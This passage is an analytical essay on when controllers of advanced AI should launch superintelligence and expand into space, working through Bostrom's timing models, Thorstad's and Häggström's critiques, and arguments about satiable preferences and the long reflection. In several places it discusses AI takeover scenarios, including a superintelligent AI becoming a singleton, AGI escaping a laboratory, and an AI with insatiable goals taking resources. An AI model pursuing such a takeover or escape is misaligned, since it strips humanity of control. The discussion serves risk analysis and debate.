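One of Thorstad's targets is an estimate that Bostrom published in 2013. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save a hundred million lives on average. Thorstad replies that this is a reduction in the total risk over a billion years, whereas people today can mostly affect the risk in their own century. The risk per century would have to stay below about two in a million for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting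 that long. Several estimates he cites put the risk this century at 15% to 20%.

If the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity would last less than five more centuries on average. Preventing a catastrophe now would still save everyone alive, but it would add only a few hundred years to the future instead of a billion.

Thorstad shows how other dangers and the duration of the protection affect a 2017 estimate of the value of spending $250 billion to reduce biological risks by 1%. In one version of that estimate, each year of life saved costs between $18 and $50. If other dangers keep the total risk at 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, and if the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, it rises to at least $35,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

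These are serious objections to the claim that reducing existential risk is always the best use of money. They matter less to a controller deciding when to launch, because a shorter future reduces the value of launching now and of launching later. A risk of 20% per century is about 0.22% a year. If h has that value, reducing launch risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of four or five years, so the developer that can gain 1.1% by waiting a year should still wait.

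Thorstad's third point is that the future population may be much smaller than Bostrom assumes. A smaller population would again lower the stakes without changing the comparison between speed and safety, unless the timing of the launch affects how many people there will be.

Surprisingly, Thorstad's argument implies that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower, because surviving one danger is worth more if another is unlikely to follow soon. Harris explains this in *Summary*, in an account of another of Thorstad's papers. Defenders of Bostrom's view can reply that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Surviving the next century would then give access to most of the billion years.

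Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model gives one reason to expect such a fall, since richer societies may spend more on safety. An advanced AI might also help to prevent wars and pandemics. But neither is certain, and the largest estimates of what is at stake depend on risk becoming extremely low. A reader replied to *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that Thorstad's disagreement is an empirical one about how risk and population will change over time, and that it leaves the moral mathematics unaffected. This seems right, but a controller still needs the empirical assumptions to be true.

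### If the future might be bad, or possible lives don't count

We have assumed so far that success would bring a future that is good on balance. Someone might doubt this because people need particular conditions to thrive and have often invented powerful tools before learning to use them wisely. A civilisation spread across the galaxies could contain much more suffering than the world does now.

The possibility of a bad future usually strengthens the case for waiting. Suppose that a launch today has a 90% chance of leading to a good future, worth 1, and a 10% chance of leading to a bad one, worth −1. The expected value is 0.8. If a year's work changes the chances to 91% and 9%, the expected value rises to 0.82, a gain of 2.5%. If failure meant no future, worth 0, the same work would raise the expected value by only 1.1%. If the bad future were more likely than the good one, the controller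 should not launch until the odds improved.

Bostrom's argument is weaker if life in space would probably be miserable, because preventing extinction would no longer protect a vast amount of value. But settling space sooner would then also be harmful, so pessimism about the future gives those who control advanced AI no reason to hurry.

A more fundamental objection is the person-affecting view, which holds that merely possible lives don't count. Thorstad mentions neutrality about creating happy people as a separate objection that might succeed even if the number of possible future people is astronomical, because if creating one happy person has no value, creating 10²¹ of them has none either.

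If this objection succeeds, neither the apparent case for speed nor Bostrom's reply to it can rely on the enormous number of possible future lives. The controller still has to consider people who are already alive. A failed launch could kill them, and a late one might not save them from dying of old age.

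## What changes if only people now alive count?

Speed matters far more on the person-affecting view, because most people now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine improves dramatically. Bostrom acknowledged in the last part of *Astronomical Waste* that someone who cares only about existing people cannot always put safety first.

How much existing people would lose from a delay depends on whether any of them could live long enough to enjoy the resources of space. If none could, extinction would shorten their lives by about 40 years on average. Bostrom considered this comparable to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not override everything else. But he thought it unreasonable to put the chance of living that long below about 1%, and even a 1% chance might be extremely valuable. Although Bill Gates does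 not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money, future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, which people may not tire of so quickly.

Existing people would then want advanced technology to arrive both safely and soon. Bostrom did not calculate how to balance the two in 2003. He attempted this in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), by asking which launch date would give people now alive the most years of life.

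### A gamble on a longer life

The paper first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that medicine developed with superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, a healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying in any year. Someone whose risk stayed at that level would live about another 1,400 years on average.

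Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%.

This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people already expect, the limit would be 33%. If it also made each of those years twice as good, the limit would be 67%. In general, it is

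1 − q₀m₁ / (q₁m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after it. Bostrom regards 1,400 years as a conservative figure because AI might also prevent accidents and infectious diseases. But the figure does require a successful AI to cure aging quickly and for everyone.

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery on a patient with severe coronary disease, who might die on the operating table but is also in danger without the operation. He thinks this is a better analogy than Russian roulette, in which anyone who refuses to play is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to be able to prevent most of these deaths.

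### How long to wait

A controller usually has more choices than now or never. Safety work can make a later launch less dangerous, but people keep dying in the meantime. If safety work reduces the risk by the same proportion every year, the wait that gives people the most years of life is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here t* is the best wait in years, and p₀ is the probability that an immediate launch would kill everyone. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and m₁ at 1/1,400, or about 0.07%. The speed of safety progress is r. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g), where ln is the natural logarithm, so a 10% annual fall makes r about 0.105. If the formula gives zero or less, the controller should launch immediately.

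The formula balances what people gain and lose by waiting slightly longer. When the launch risk is p, safety work reduces it by about rp a year. Each person also gets to live through the extra year, which is one part in 1,400 (or m₁) of what a successful launch would give them. But a fraction m₀ of people die during that year, and each of them loses a 1 − p chance of a very long life. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

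rp + m₁ > m₀(1 − p).

A controller should wait whenever the risk p is above (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If the risk falls by 10% a year, that limit is about 19%. A controller that starts at 20% should then wait about 8 months, and one that starts at 50% should wait about 9.4 years.

If only people now alive count, a controller that starts with a 10% launch risk should launch at once. On the impersonal view, with the same rate of safety progress and a background risk of 0.1% a year, it would wait about 22 years, until the launch risk had fallen to around 1%. The difference comes almost entirely from ordinary mortality, which Bostrom's model sets at 25 times that background risk.

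The recommended wait is longest when safety progress is moderate. For an initial risk of 50%, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends launching immediately if the risk falls by 1% a year, because waiting would achieve too little. It recommends waiting 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, 3.9 years at 50%, and 1.7 years at 90%, because the safety work is soon done. With no progress, it recommends launching immediately even at a risk of 95%.

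### What people want from a longer life

Bostrom then adds pure time preference. At a discount rate of 3%, 40 years of expected life are worth about 18 of today's years and 1,400 are worth about 33. A successful launch would less than double the value of a person's remaining life, so people have more to lose relative to what they could gain and should wait longer. Discounting gave a controller a reason to hurry on the impersonal view, because the years before the launch counted for almost nothing beside the vast future after it, but those years are a large part of what is at stake for someone alive today.

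Life might also be better after the launch. If each year were twice as good, people would have more to gain and should launch sooner. If the improvement is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to launch sooner rather than later, because impatient people want the better life to start as soon as possible. But with the 3% discount rate and the risk falling by 10% a year, a controller should never launch at a risk above about 34%, however good life would be afterwards, because waiting would improve people's chances of reaching that life.

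Bostrom next adjusts for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Using estimates from health economics, he raises the value of a person's remaining life to the power of 0.74, so that twice as much life is only about 1.7 times as good. This is fairly mild risk aversion, because someone with these preferences would accept the coin flip if winning gave them 2.6 times as much life, a bet that many people would probably refuse.

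The waits below assume that safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With life twice as good after launch | launch now | launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
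| With risk aversion | launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

When the initial risk is 20%, these adjustments matter less than the assumption that 2.5% of people die each year. In a world of about eight billion people, that is 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. His model spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people die when they are old.

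A successful launch would make everyone still alive young again, so the harm from a year's delay depends on how many people die in that year. If m₀ is 0.8%, then under the basic formula the best time to launch is when the risk falls to about 6%. A controller that starts at 20% would then wait about 11 years instead of 8 months. The best wait would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older, but still years longer than in Bostrom's model.

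### A controller's own lifetime

Bostrom uses averages for the world's population and does not calculate the best launch date for a single person. One can apply his basic formula to a controller who thinks only of their own survival by setting m₀ to one divided by the number of years they expect to live. The results below assume an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

| Years left to live | Best wait | Risk at launch |
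|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 months | 48% |
| 20 | 4.3 years | 32% |
| 40 | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 60 | 12.7 years | 13% |

A controller with 20 years left would launch about eight years sooner than one with 60 years left, and at more than twice the risk. The actual waits would probably be longer, because someone who expects to live another 20 years usually has much less than a 1 in 20 chance of dying in the next year, and a greater chance later. But age would still matter, and an old controller could do best for themselves by taking a risk that would be foolish for nearly everyone else.

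Bostrom likewise concludes that old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people. Controllers are likely to be rich, so they have more to lose than most people their age. They may also have grandchildren who could safely wait much longer. Bostrom thinks concern for younger relatives roughly cancels out across the population, because young people also want to save their parents and grandparents. But it may not cancel out for an elderly controller whose parents are dead.

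Bostrom rejects the view that a person who has reached about seventy has had a full life and gains little from living longer. If that were right, old controllers would have much less reason to rush, and the best launch date for everyone would be significantly later. He suspects the view seems plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

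Better medicine could let an old controller wait. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, even without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. A controller could try to bring this about by using less powerful AI for medical research. Some readers of his paper complained that he treats such medical progress as a variation on the model and never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom agreed in the discussion that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but said it had been slow so far.

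### A fast approach and a short pause

Bostrom's basic model assumes that safety work advances at the same rate at every stage. He thinks it will probably go faster once researchers have the finished system, because they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. His next model therefore separates the time spent developing AGI from a deliberate pause between having it and deploying it widely.

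In one version of the model, AGI is available immediately. The launch risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 50%, it falls to 35% after about four months and 26% after 1.3 years. Another five years would reduce it only to about 20%, and people would keep dying in the meantime. The optimal pause is therefore 1.3 years. It is less than four months if the initial risk is 5%, and 6.3 years if the initial risk is 80%.

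If the controller can also speed up development, doing so is often optimal in the model. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years and the launch risk is now 20%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends getting to AGI immediately, if that is possible, and then pausing for 1.3 years, which would bring the launch forward by 3.7 years. If the initial risk is 80%, it recommends launching two or three years later than the normal arrival date.

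Bostrom would rather reach AGI quickly and save the delay for the end, when researchers can learn most from it. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also worries that an early pause could backfire. People might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Hardware and algorithms might also keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advanced explosively when the pause ended.

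The case for speed here depends on the burst of safety progress after AGI arrives. Bostrom chose the size of that burst for illustration, and nobody has measured it. The model also assumes that AGI does no harm until somebody launches it. If it could escape from the laboratory or be stolen, racing to build it would be dangerous even for a controller who intended to pause. The controller must also be able to pause once AGI is built. That may depend on which of three kinds of pause Bostrom describes is available: one by a leading developer, one imposed by a government or one agreed between countries.

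A controller will not know exactly how dangerous its AI is, so Bostrom adds safety tests to the model. At first, the launch risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. The researchers run a new test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and the system's probability of failing the test equals its current risk.

For a simpler example, suppose that the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 80%. If the system passes two tests in a row, there is a 95% chance that it is the safer kind. If it fails both, there is a 98% chance that it is the more dangerous kind. The tests are much worse at telling a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Testing is still better than choosing a launch date in advance, because the controller can launch early when the results are good and keep working when they are bad. It helps only if the controller is prepared to act on bad results.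 The expected delay is typically no more than a year or two, unless the initial risk was high.

### Longer lives or higher incomes

Large risks are acceptable in Bostrom's models because the reward is a longer life, and greater wealth alone would justify much less risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studied how long to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but could cause human extinction in any year. As Bostrom summarises it, the answer depends greatly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and the tolerable risk is much larger if AI also helps people live longer.

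Suppose AI increases everyone's consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. It should stop running once a 1% chance of losing a year of life outweighs a 10% rise in consumption, which happens when people value a year of life at more than ten times their annual consumption. If they now value it at six times, AI should keep running for now.

If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, reaching that point takes 40 years of growth, and the total risk of extinction by then is about 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, it takes less than five years, and the total risk is about 4%. A fairly small change in how much people value additional consumption therefore reduces the acceptable risk by a factor of about eight.

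Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, at least if people care equally about each year. Doubling everyone's remaining life would then justify a single risk of death of up to 50%, even if they had no use for more consumption. A controller who is already very rich has little to gain from further growth but could gain a great deal from a cure for aging.

### Would people accept this gamble?

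One reader of Bostrom's paper objected to a footnote that allows the launch risk to mean the expected share of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone dies. The go/no-go calculation then treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The reader thought almost everyone would find the plan horrible. If future generations matter even slightly, the gamble is even worse than the plan, because the plan's survivors could have descendants.

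The same reader pointed out that launching at very high risk can also be optimal under the more elaborate models. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work reduces it by 5% a year, the optimal time to launch under the basic timing formula is when the risk is still 32%.

Bostrom replied in the discussion that the go/no-go model shows only that launching would increase life expectancy on certain assumptions. He said it was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that it leaves out important considerations such as fairness. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. The lottery would also have very unequal results.

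This reply answers the charge that Bostrom himself recommends the gamble. The distinction between killing people and allowing progress is less helpful to a controller, who would be launching the AI, not just letting others launch it. The reply also doesn't address the loss of future generations, which the model excludes by design.

Another reader objected that death may not be the worst possible outcome. An AI that obeyed a few powerful people might let them keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the acceptable risk in the go/no-go model would fall from 97% to 49%. On the other hand, Bostrom notes that a misaligned AI might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept a higher risk of misalignment.

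Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, argues that Bostrom's paper pays too little attention to what people want. He suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. The paper allows for risk aversion, but for much less than this. If people are that cautious, the waits in Bostrom's tables are far too short.

Häggström also criticises the paper for ignoring consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The comparison with surgery is weak here, because a patient can refuse an operation and leave other patients free to have theirs, whereas one launch would decide for everybody. On Bostrom's account, the young and the old should prefer different dates, so any date that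 suits the controller will be wrong for many other people.

### Leaving out future generations

Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom considers only people alive today. Bostrom says so openly and leaves the impersonal view for future work, but Häggström thinks this gives Bostrom deniability. If anyone calls the conclusions reckless, Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström finds it irresponsible to publish this half of the analysis first, because policymakers may act on it before the other half appears.

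The paper warns that its analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In the discussion, Bostrom said that he would not defend the paper's moral view as correct or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that studying the parts separately is useful. His critics replied that the paper often states its conclusions without this qualification, for instance when it calls surgery the appropriate analogy. That criticism seems fair, because a reader who remembers only the analogy would not know that it depends on ignoring everyone who might be born later.

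Many people now alive also want their children to have children, or want humanity to continue after their own deaths. A person-affecting view that counted these wishes, as well as years of life, would give some weight to humanity's survival. Bostrom argued in the discussion that governments behave more as if only their present citizens mattered than as if all possible future people counted equally. For example, they spend far more on current services than on preventing climate change. This is true, but on many views between these extremes, extinction is much worse than eight billion ordinary deaths.

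The essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* questions whether Bostrom's earlier argument about future generations applies to AI. It objects that the argument concerned disasters that would permanently end all intelligent life on Earth, such as a massive asteroid impact, whereas an AI that killed everyone might build a civilisation of its own. But Bostrom's argument covered every existential risk, not only extinction. On the impersonal view, a civilisation of machines that had no experiences, or whose lives were bad, would be an existential catastrophe. A controller could discount the danger only if it had good reason to expect that the AI's future would be valuable too.

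Even a modest concern for future generations can push the best launch date back by years. The reader who objected to Bostrom's footnote also tested a version of the basic model in which people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for everyone who might live later. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, this concern lengthens the best wait from about 9 years to nearly 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

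## Would the controllers want fast expansion?

Showing that a controller ought to wait, or ought to hurry, does not show what it would do. People who already have supreme power, good health and more money than they can spend may see no point in filling the galaxy with factories. The argument from weak motivation turns this thought into a prediction about a secure controller, meaning one that no rival can threaten or overtake:

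1. Most human wants are satiable, so a limited amount of resources meets them almost completely.
2. A secure controller already has more than that amount, or soon will.
3. Fast expansion brings disruption and risk.
4. A secure controller therefore has little to gain from fast expansion and something to lose, so it will probably not hurry.

This version combines points from several authors. The closest published statement is a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) that lists reasons why people with overwhelming power might not use all of it. Bostrom draws a different conclusion from the list.

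Expansion here means the growth of industry and the settlement of space, and the premises apply best to space. A controller can live comfortably without settling other galaxies, but one who is growing old may badly want the medicine that better AI could provide. Industry falls in between. If the industrial base doubled every year, it would be about a thousand times larger after ten years. The first few doublings could end poverty, but the later ones would add less to anyone's comfort while laws and governments struggled to keep up.

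### What stops people from taking everything

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to become a singleton. He lists several reasons a human organisation might not. Its preferences may be bounded, so that no amount of resources could satisfy it beyond a certain level. Its decision rules may not aim at the best possible result. It may be confused about what would happen, its members may not trust one another, and the drawbacks of a takeover may be too great.

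Bostrom wrote this list about people, and he then suggests that each restraint could fail for a superintelligent AI. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a short retelling of the chapter, likewise concludes that human considerations kept the United States from using its nuclear monopoly to rule the world, but that a dominant AI might face few such barriers. The list therefore supports the argument from weak motivation only where people still decide what the AI does.

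Bostrom illustrates human preferences with two bets. A person will not usually stake all their money on a coin flip that might double it, and a state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of making it ten times larger. Both bets are fair, because on average they leave the bettor with the same amount of money or land. Refusing them shows that people value additional resources less than the ones they already have, but not that they ever have enough. For example, someone who gained equally from every doubling of their wealth would refuse both bets and still always want more.

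The decision rules people use give more direct support to the view that controllers might not want fast expansion. Some people look for a result that is good enough and then stop, which economists call satisficing. A government that wanted every citizen to have a good house and a long life would have no reason to build more factories once everyone had both. Others refuse certain actions whatever the benefits. Bostrom adds that people often act out an identity or a social role instead of pursuing a goal as far as possible. For example, a president who sees herself as the guardian of a constitution may never consider how many galaxies her country could settle.

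Conspirators have a problem trusting each other. Suppose that sixty people in a group of a hundred seize power and exclude the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could exclude the other fifteen. Anyone who can foresee this has a reason to uphold the existing rules, even if they would be among the first sixty.

Most of these restraints concern taking power from other people, but settling an empty galaxy takes nothing from anybody. It avoids the drawbacks of conquest and most of the moral objections to it. Members of a coalition might still quarrel over who gets which galaxies, but nobody would have to lose what they already had.

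Uncertainty does remain a reason to hesitate over expanding into space. Bostrom points out that successful revolutions often fail to produce what their leaders promised, which makes people hesitate before doing anything irreversible and unprecedented. Sending out probes that nobody can recall would be both. But a controller with a superintelligent adviser could foresee the results much better than any revolutionary. Such a controller might also be able to use its power with less effort and harm. Bostrom imagines a nation so far ahead that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button without hurting anyone. He concludes that a future power with superintelligence would be more likely to form a singleton than the historical record suggests.

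His conclusion applies to human powers as well as machines. Advanced AI would remove much of the confusion and cost that have held people back so far, but it would not necessarily change what they want. The argument from weak motivation therefore depends mainly on its first two premises.

### How much is enough?

Suppose a controller's satisfaction is R/(R + 1), where R is the number of stars whose energy it can use. Its satisfaction rises with every extra star but never reaches 1. A second controller has an insatiable, linear preference, so twice as many stars are always exactly twice as good for it.

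| Resources | Satiable controller | Linear controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 stars | 0.9 | 9 |
| 99 stars | 0.99 | 99 |
| 1 galaxy (10¹¹ stars) | 0.99999999999 | 10¹¹ |
| 20 billion galaxies | less than 10⁻¹¹ higher | 2 × 10²¹ |

The satiable controller gets almost everything it could want from the first hundred stars. Once it has a galaxy, the rest of the affectable universe adds less than one part in 100 billion to the value it already has. It should therefore refuse to gamble its galaxy for all the others if the chance of losing is even one in 100 billion. A linear controller in the same position should accept the gamble if the chance of winning is better than one in 20 billion.

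Satiable preferences make a controller cautious only once it has enough. If it had only one star, it could almost double its satisfaction by winning the other galaxies, so it should accept nearly a 50% risk of losing everything. The second premise, that the controller already has more than enough, is therefore just as important as the first.

Under the formula, a controller who was half satisfied with humanity's present energy use would reach a satisfaction of 0.999 with a thousand times as much. That is still less than the energy of the sunlight that falls on the Earth, and the Sun gives off about twenty trillion times as much energy as humanity now uses. If industry doubled every year, it would reach the thousandfold level in ten years, and the controller would then have practically no reason to leave the solar system.

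Many preferences lie between these two types. For example, a controller might gain equally from every doubling of its resources. Going from one star to a galaxy takes about 37 doublings, and going from one galaxy to 20 billion takes another 34. The second step would be worth nearly as much as the first, so this controller would keep expanding for a long time, but it would never risk losing everything to expand further.

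A linear controller without pure time preference loses very little by waiting, even though it wants every galaxy eventually. On Ord's figures, each year of delay puts about one part in 5 billion of the galaxies out of reach, so such a controller would wait a thousand years for a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of success.

A satiable controller that doesn't yet have enough may be more impatient than an insatiable one. A person with 30 years to live and a satisfaction of 0.5 out of 1 loses half of what each year of waiting could have offered. If they don't care what happens after their death, a 30-year delay means they lose everything they hoped to gain. Poor or mortal controllers with ordinary wants may therefore push harder for speed than rich ones who want to fill the universe with happy people.

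### Colonies that nobody could control

A secure government may also have a strong reason to keep everyone at home. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that a central government might forbid distant colonies because it could not control them. An order takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, and a reply takes as long to return. Orders to the far side of the galaxy would take tens of thousands of years. By then the colonists might have different values and better weapons, and their descendants might return as rivals.

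The safest policy for a singleton that values its supremacy is to let nobody leave. Bostrom defines a singleton partly by its ability to prevent any threat to its supremacy, and it would give up that ability if it let independent settlers go. It could easily stop the first ship, but it might never be able to stop the colonies that ship founded.

A satiated government sees little benefit in colonies, whereas Hanson's government sees a danger in them. This difference affects how long the delay lasts, because a government that merely lacks interest may not bother to stop an enthusiastic group of settlers, while one that fears for its position would watch every launch site to stop them from leaving.

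Advanced AI might weaken Hanson's reason. A government could send machines instead of people and program them to follow its instructions wherever they went. The machines could secure matter and energy without founding new societies. But the government would have to trust that copies of copies of those machines would keep following its instructions for millions of years, with nobody nearby to correct them. A cautious government might study the problem for centuries before launching anything.

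### The long reflection

A controller who cares about the future may have a better reason to wait than keeping power. In *The precipice*, Ord proposed that humanity first bring existential risk down to a low and stable level, and then work out what kind of future would be best before taking any irreversible steps. He and MacAskill call this period of working things out the long reflection. It could last for centuries, while people lived ordinary lives in which philosophy was only one activity.

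Settling space is the obvious step to postpone. If probes were launched with mistaken values, a later radio signal could overtake them on a long journey, but they might ignore it, and nobody could force them to turn back. Reflecting for a thousand years first would mean losing only about one in 5 million reachable galaxies, which seems a small loss if it improved how people used the rest.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, an essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, gives a reason to expect such improvements. He puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%, but he thinks that if it does survive, the future will probably be less than 10% as good as the best people could feasibly achieve. If these figures were exactly 80% and 10%, raising the second to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing every risk to survival. Even a rise from 10% to 10.1% would make the future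 1% better, which on Ord's figures would compensate for the galaxies lost in about 50 million years of waiting.

MacAskill uses "viatopia" to mean a state from which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. A society in this state would probably face very little existential risk, leave room for many moral views, and make major decisions carefully. He treats the long reflection as one proposal for what viatopia might look like, and warns against committing now to any particular picture of an ideal future.

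Hanson objects that the long reflection would require far more control than its supporters think. Societies change through countless small choices, which within a few decades can add up to something that nobody could reasonably undo. To prevent all irreversible change for centuries, a world government would have to interfere in people's lives much more than it would to prevent nuclear wars or pandemics. People who grew up under it might come to think that a world without change was right. If ending the reflection required wide agreement, a small group could keep it going forever.

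This is a serious objection to stopping all change in society. It is less serious if only launching probes to other stars is banned, because music, marriage, politics and medicine could go on changing. But somebody would still have to enforce this narrower ban, and people's values might change during the reflection for reasons unrelated to good arguments. A controller could also announce a long reflection because it was comfortable and did not want to decide anything, and for the first few centuries nobody would be able to distinguish this from a sincere reflection.

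### Putting it off for ever

A controller may sincerely intend to go ahead and still never do it. In a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes two ways this could happen. He is writing about launching superintelligence, but the same reasoning applies to settling space.

The first depends on hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future. Bostrom's example is a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. A constant discount rate could explain the hesitation only if it were about 50% a minute, which would be absurd for the swimmer's other decisions.

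Suppose that a controller gives something t years away only 1/(1 + t) of its full value. A launch would cause 10 units of harm from upheaval on the day and bring 15 units of benefit a year later. Ten years before the launch, the harm counts for 10/11, or 0.91, and the benefit for 15/12, or 1.25, so the controller plans to launch. On the day itself, the harm counts for the full 10 and the benefit for only 7.5, so the controller postpones the launch for another ten years, and then does the same again. If the controller discounted the future at a constant yearly rate, the comparison would come out the same way at any distance, and the controller would either launch as planned or never plan to launch.

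Bostrom's second route to endless delay doesn't require such inconsistency. The people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, so that it suits them to wait for decades. After those decades, other young and healthy people may have replaced them and have their own reasons to wait.

In Bostrom's basic model, replacing the people in charge would not by itself delay the launch of superintelligence forever. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year, directors who always have about 60 years to live will launch when it reaches 13%, however often they are replaced. The delay becomes endless only if each generation has a new reason to wait, such as a stricter safety standard or better medicine that makes waiting even less dangerous. If people could live as long without superintelligence as with it, a longer life would no longer be a reason to launch. Bostrom argues that even then, it could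 be best to launch without an extremely long delay if life afterwards would be much better, people had some pure time preference and safety kept improving.

Competition among several developers would probably prevent endless postponement, since a leader's pause loses its point once someone else catches up. Bostrom worries more about a single dominant actor, or an international body with wide discretion over timing. He thinks a government moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a political movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful. A tightly enforced international ban carries a greater risk of becoming permanent, because development could not continue elsewhere. Advocates of a long ban may not want it to be permanent. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence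 eventually.

A linear controller would lose very few galaxies by waiting even a million years, but would lose all of them by never leaving. A satiable controller with a comfortable solar system would barely notice the difference between a long delay and an endless one, and so would have little reason to guard against postponing for ever. *Better Futures* recommends explicitly temporary commitments to keep options open. For example, a ban on launches could expire after a century unless the government voted to renew it. Somebody would then have to defend each extension, though this wouldn't help much if every generation were happy to vote for one.

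### One want that never runs out

The first premise is only that most wants are satiable, and a single exception might defeat the argument. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI with many wants is insatiable if any one of them is. A diver whose equipment fails will fight for air but doesn't want to pile up oxygen canisters at home. Someone who also wants to make the world better, though, will keep looking for ways to improve it after they have enough air.

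The earlier formula shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that a controller's satisfaction is

R/(R + 1) + cR,

where c is a very small number. If c is 10⁻¹⁵, the second term is far too small to affect any decision about life on Earth. But the energy of every star in 20 billion galaxies would add 2 million to the controller's satisfaction, while the first term can never add more than 1. A want that nobody had ever noticed would then dominate the decision about space.

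But if c is 10⁻³⁰, all those stars would add only two billionths. That is still more than the satiable want could gain beyond the first galaxy, but a little political trouble at home could outweigh it. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the whole set of wants is insatiable in both cases. Whether the controller acts on the insatiable want depends on how strong it is and how serious the drawbacks of expansion are.

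People may also not follow the formula consistently. A human controller can decide that it has done enough and stop, even though doing more would be slightly better by its own standards. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many complicated goals would probably have at least one that can never be fully satisfied. The same could be true of a large coalition, since each additional member makes it more likely that someone wants something without limit. But that member would have to persuade the others, whereas a single mind only has to add up its own preferences.

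They also argue that a goal can use up unlimited resources even if it looks easy to achieve. An AI that wanted only to paint one car red could keep spending energy to make sure the car was red and to stop anyone from painting it blue. A human government might similarly want to be certain that nobody could ever overthrow it.

A government's desire for certainty about its safety can be satisfied, unlike a desire for happy people in every galaxy. If the government is already 99.9999% safe, no number of stars can make it more than one part in a million safer. It would expand for that gain only if expansion took almost no resources and created no new dangers.

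### Expansion may be cheap

Self-replicating probes could let the controller expand with very little effort or disruption. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, machines on Mercury do almost all the work, so reaching a billion galaxies would take the controller hardly more effort than reaching a thousand. Since nobody lives on Mercury, the project could leave daily life on Earth almost unchanged.

A controller could keep its present comforts and also expand to other stars. Yudkowsky and Soares use this point to explain why chimpanzees are endangered. People already have plenty of land, but they can take the chimpanzees' forest without giving any of it up. Most people don't hate chimpanzees, but a modest wish for timber is enough to make them take the forest.

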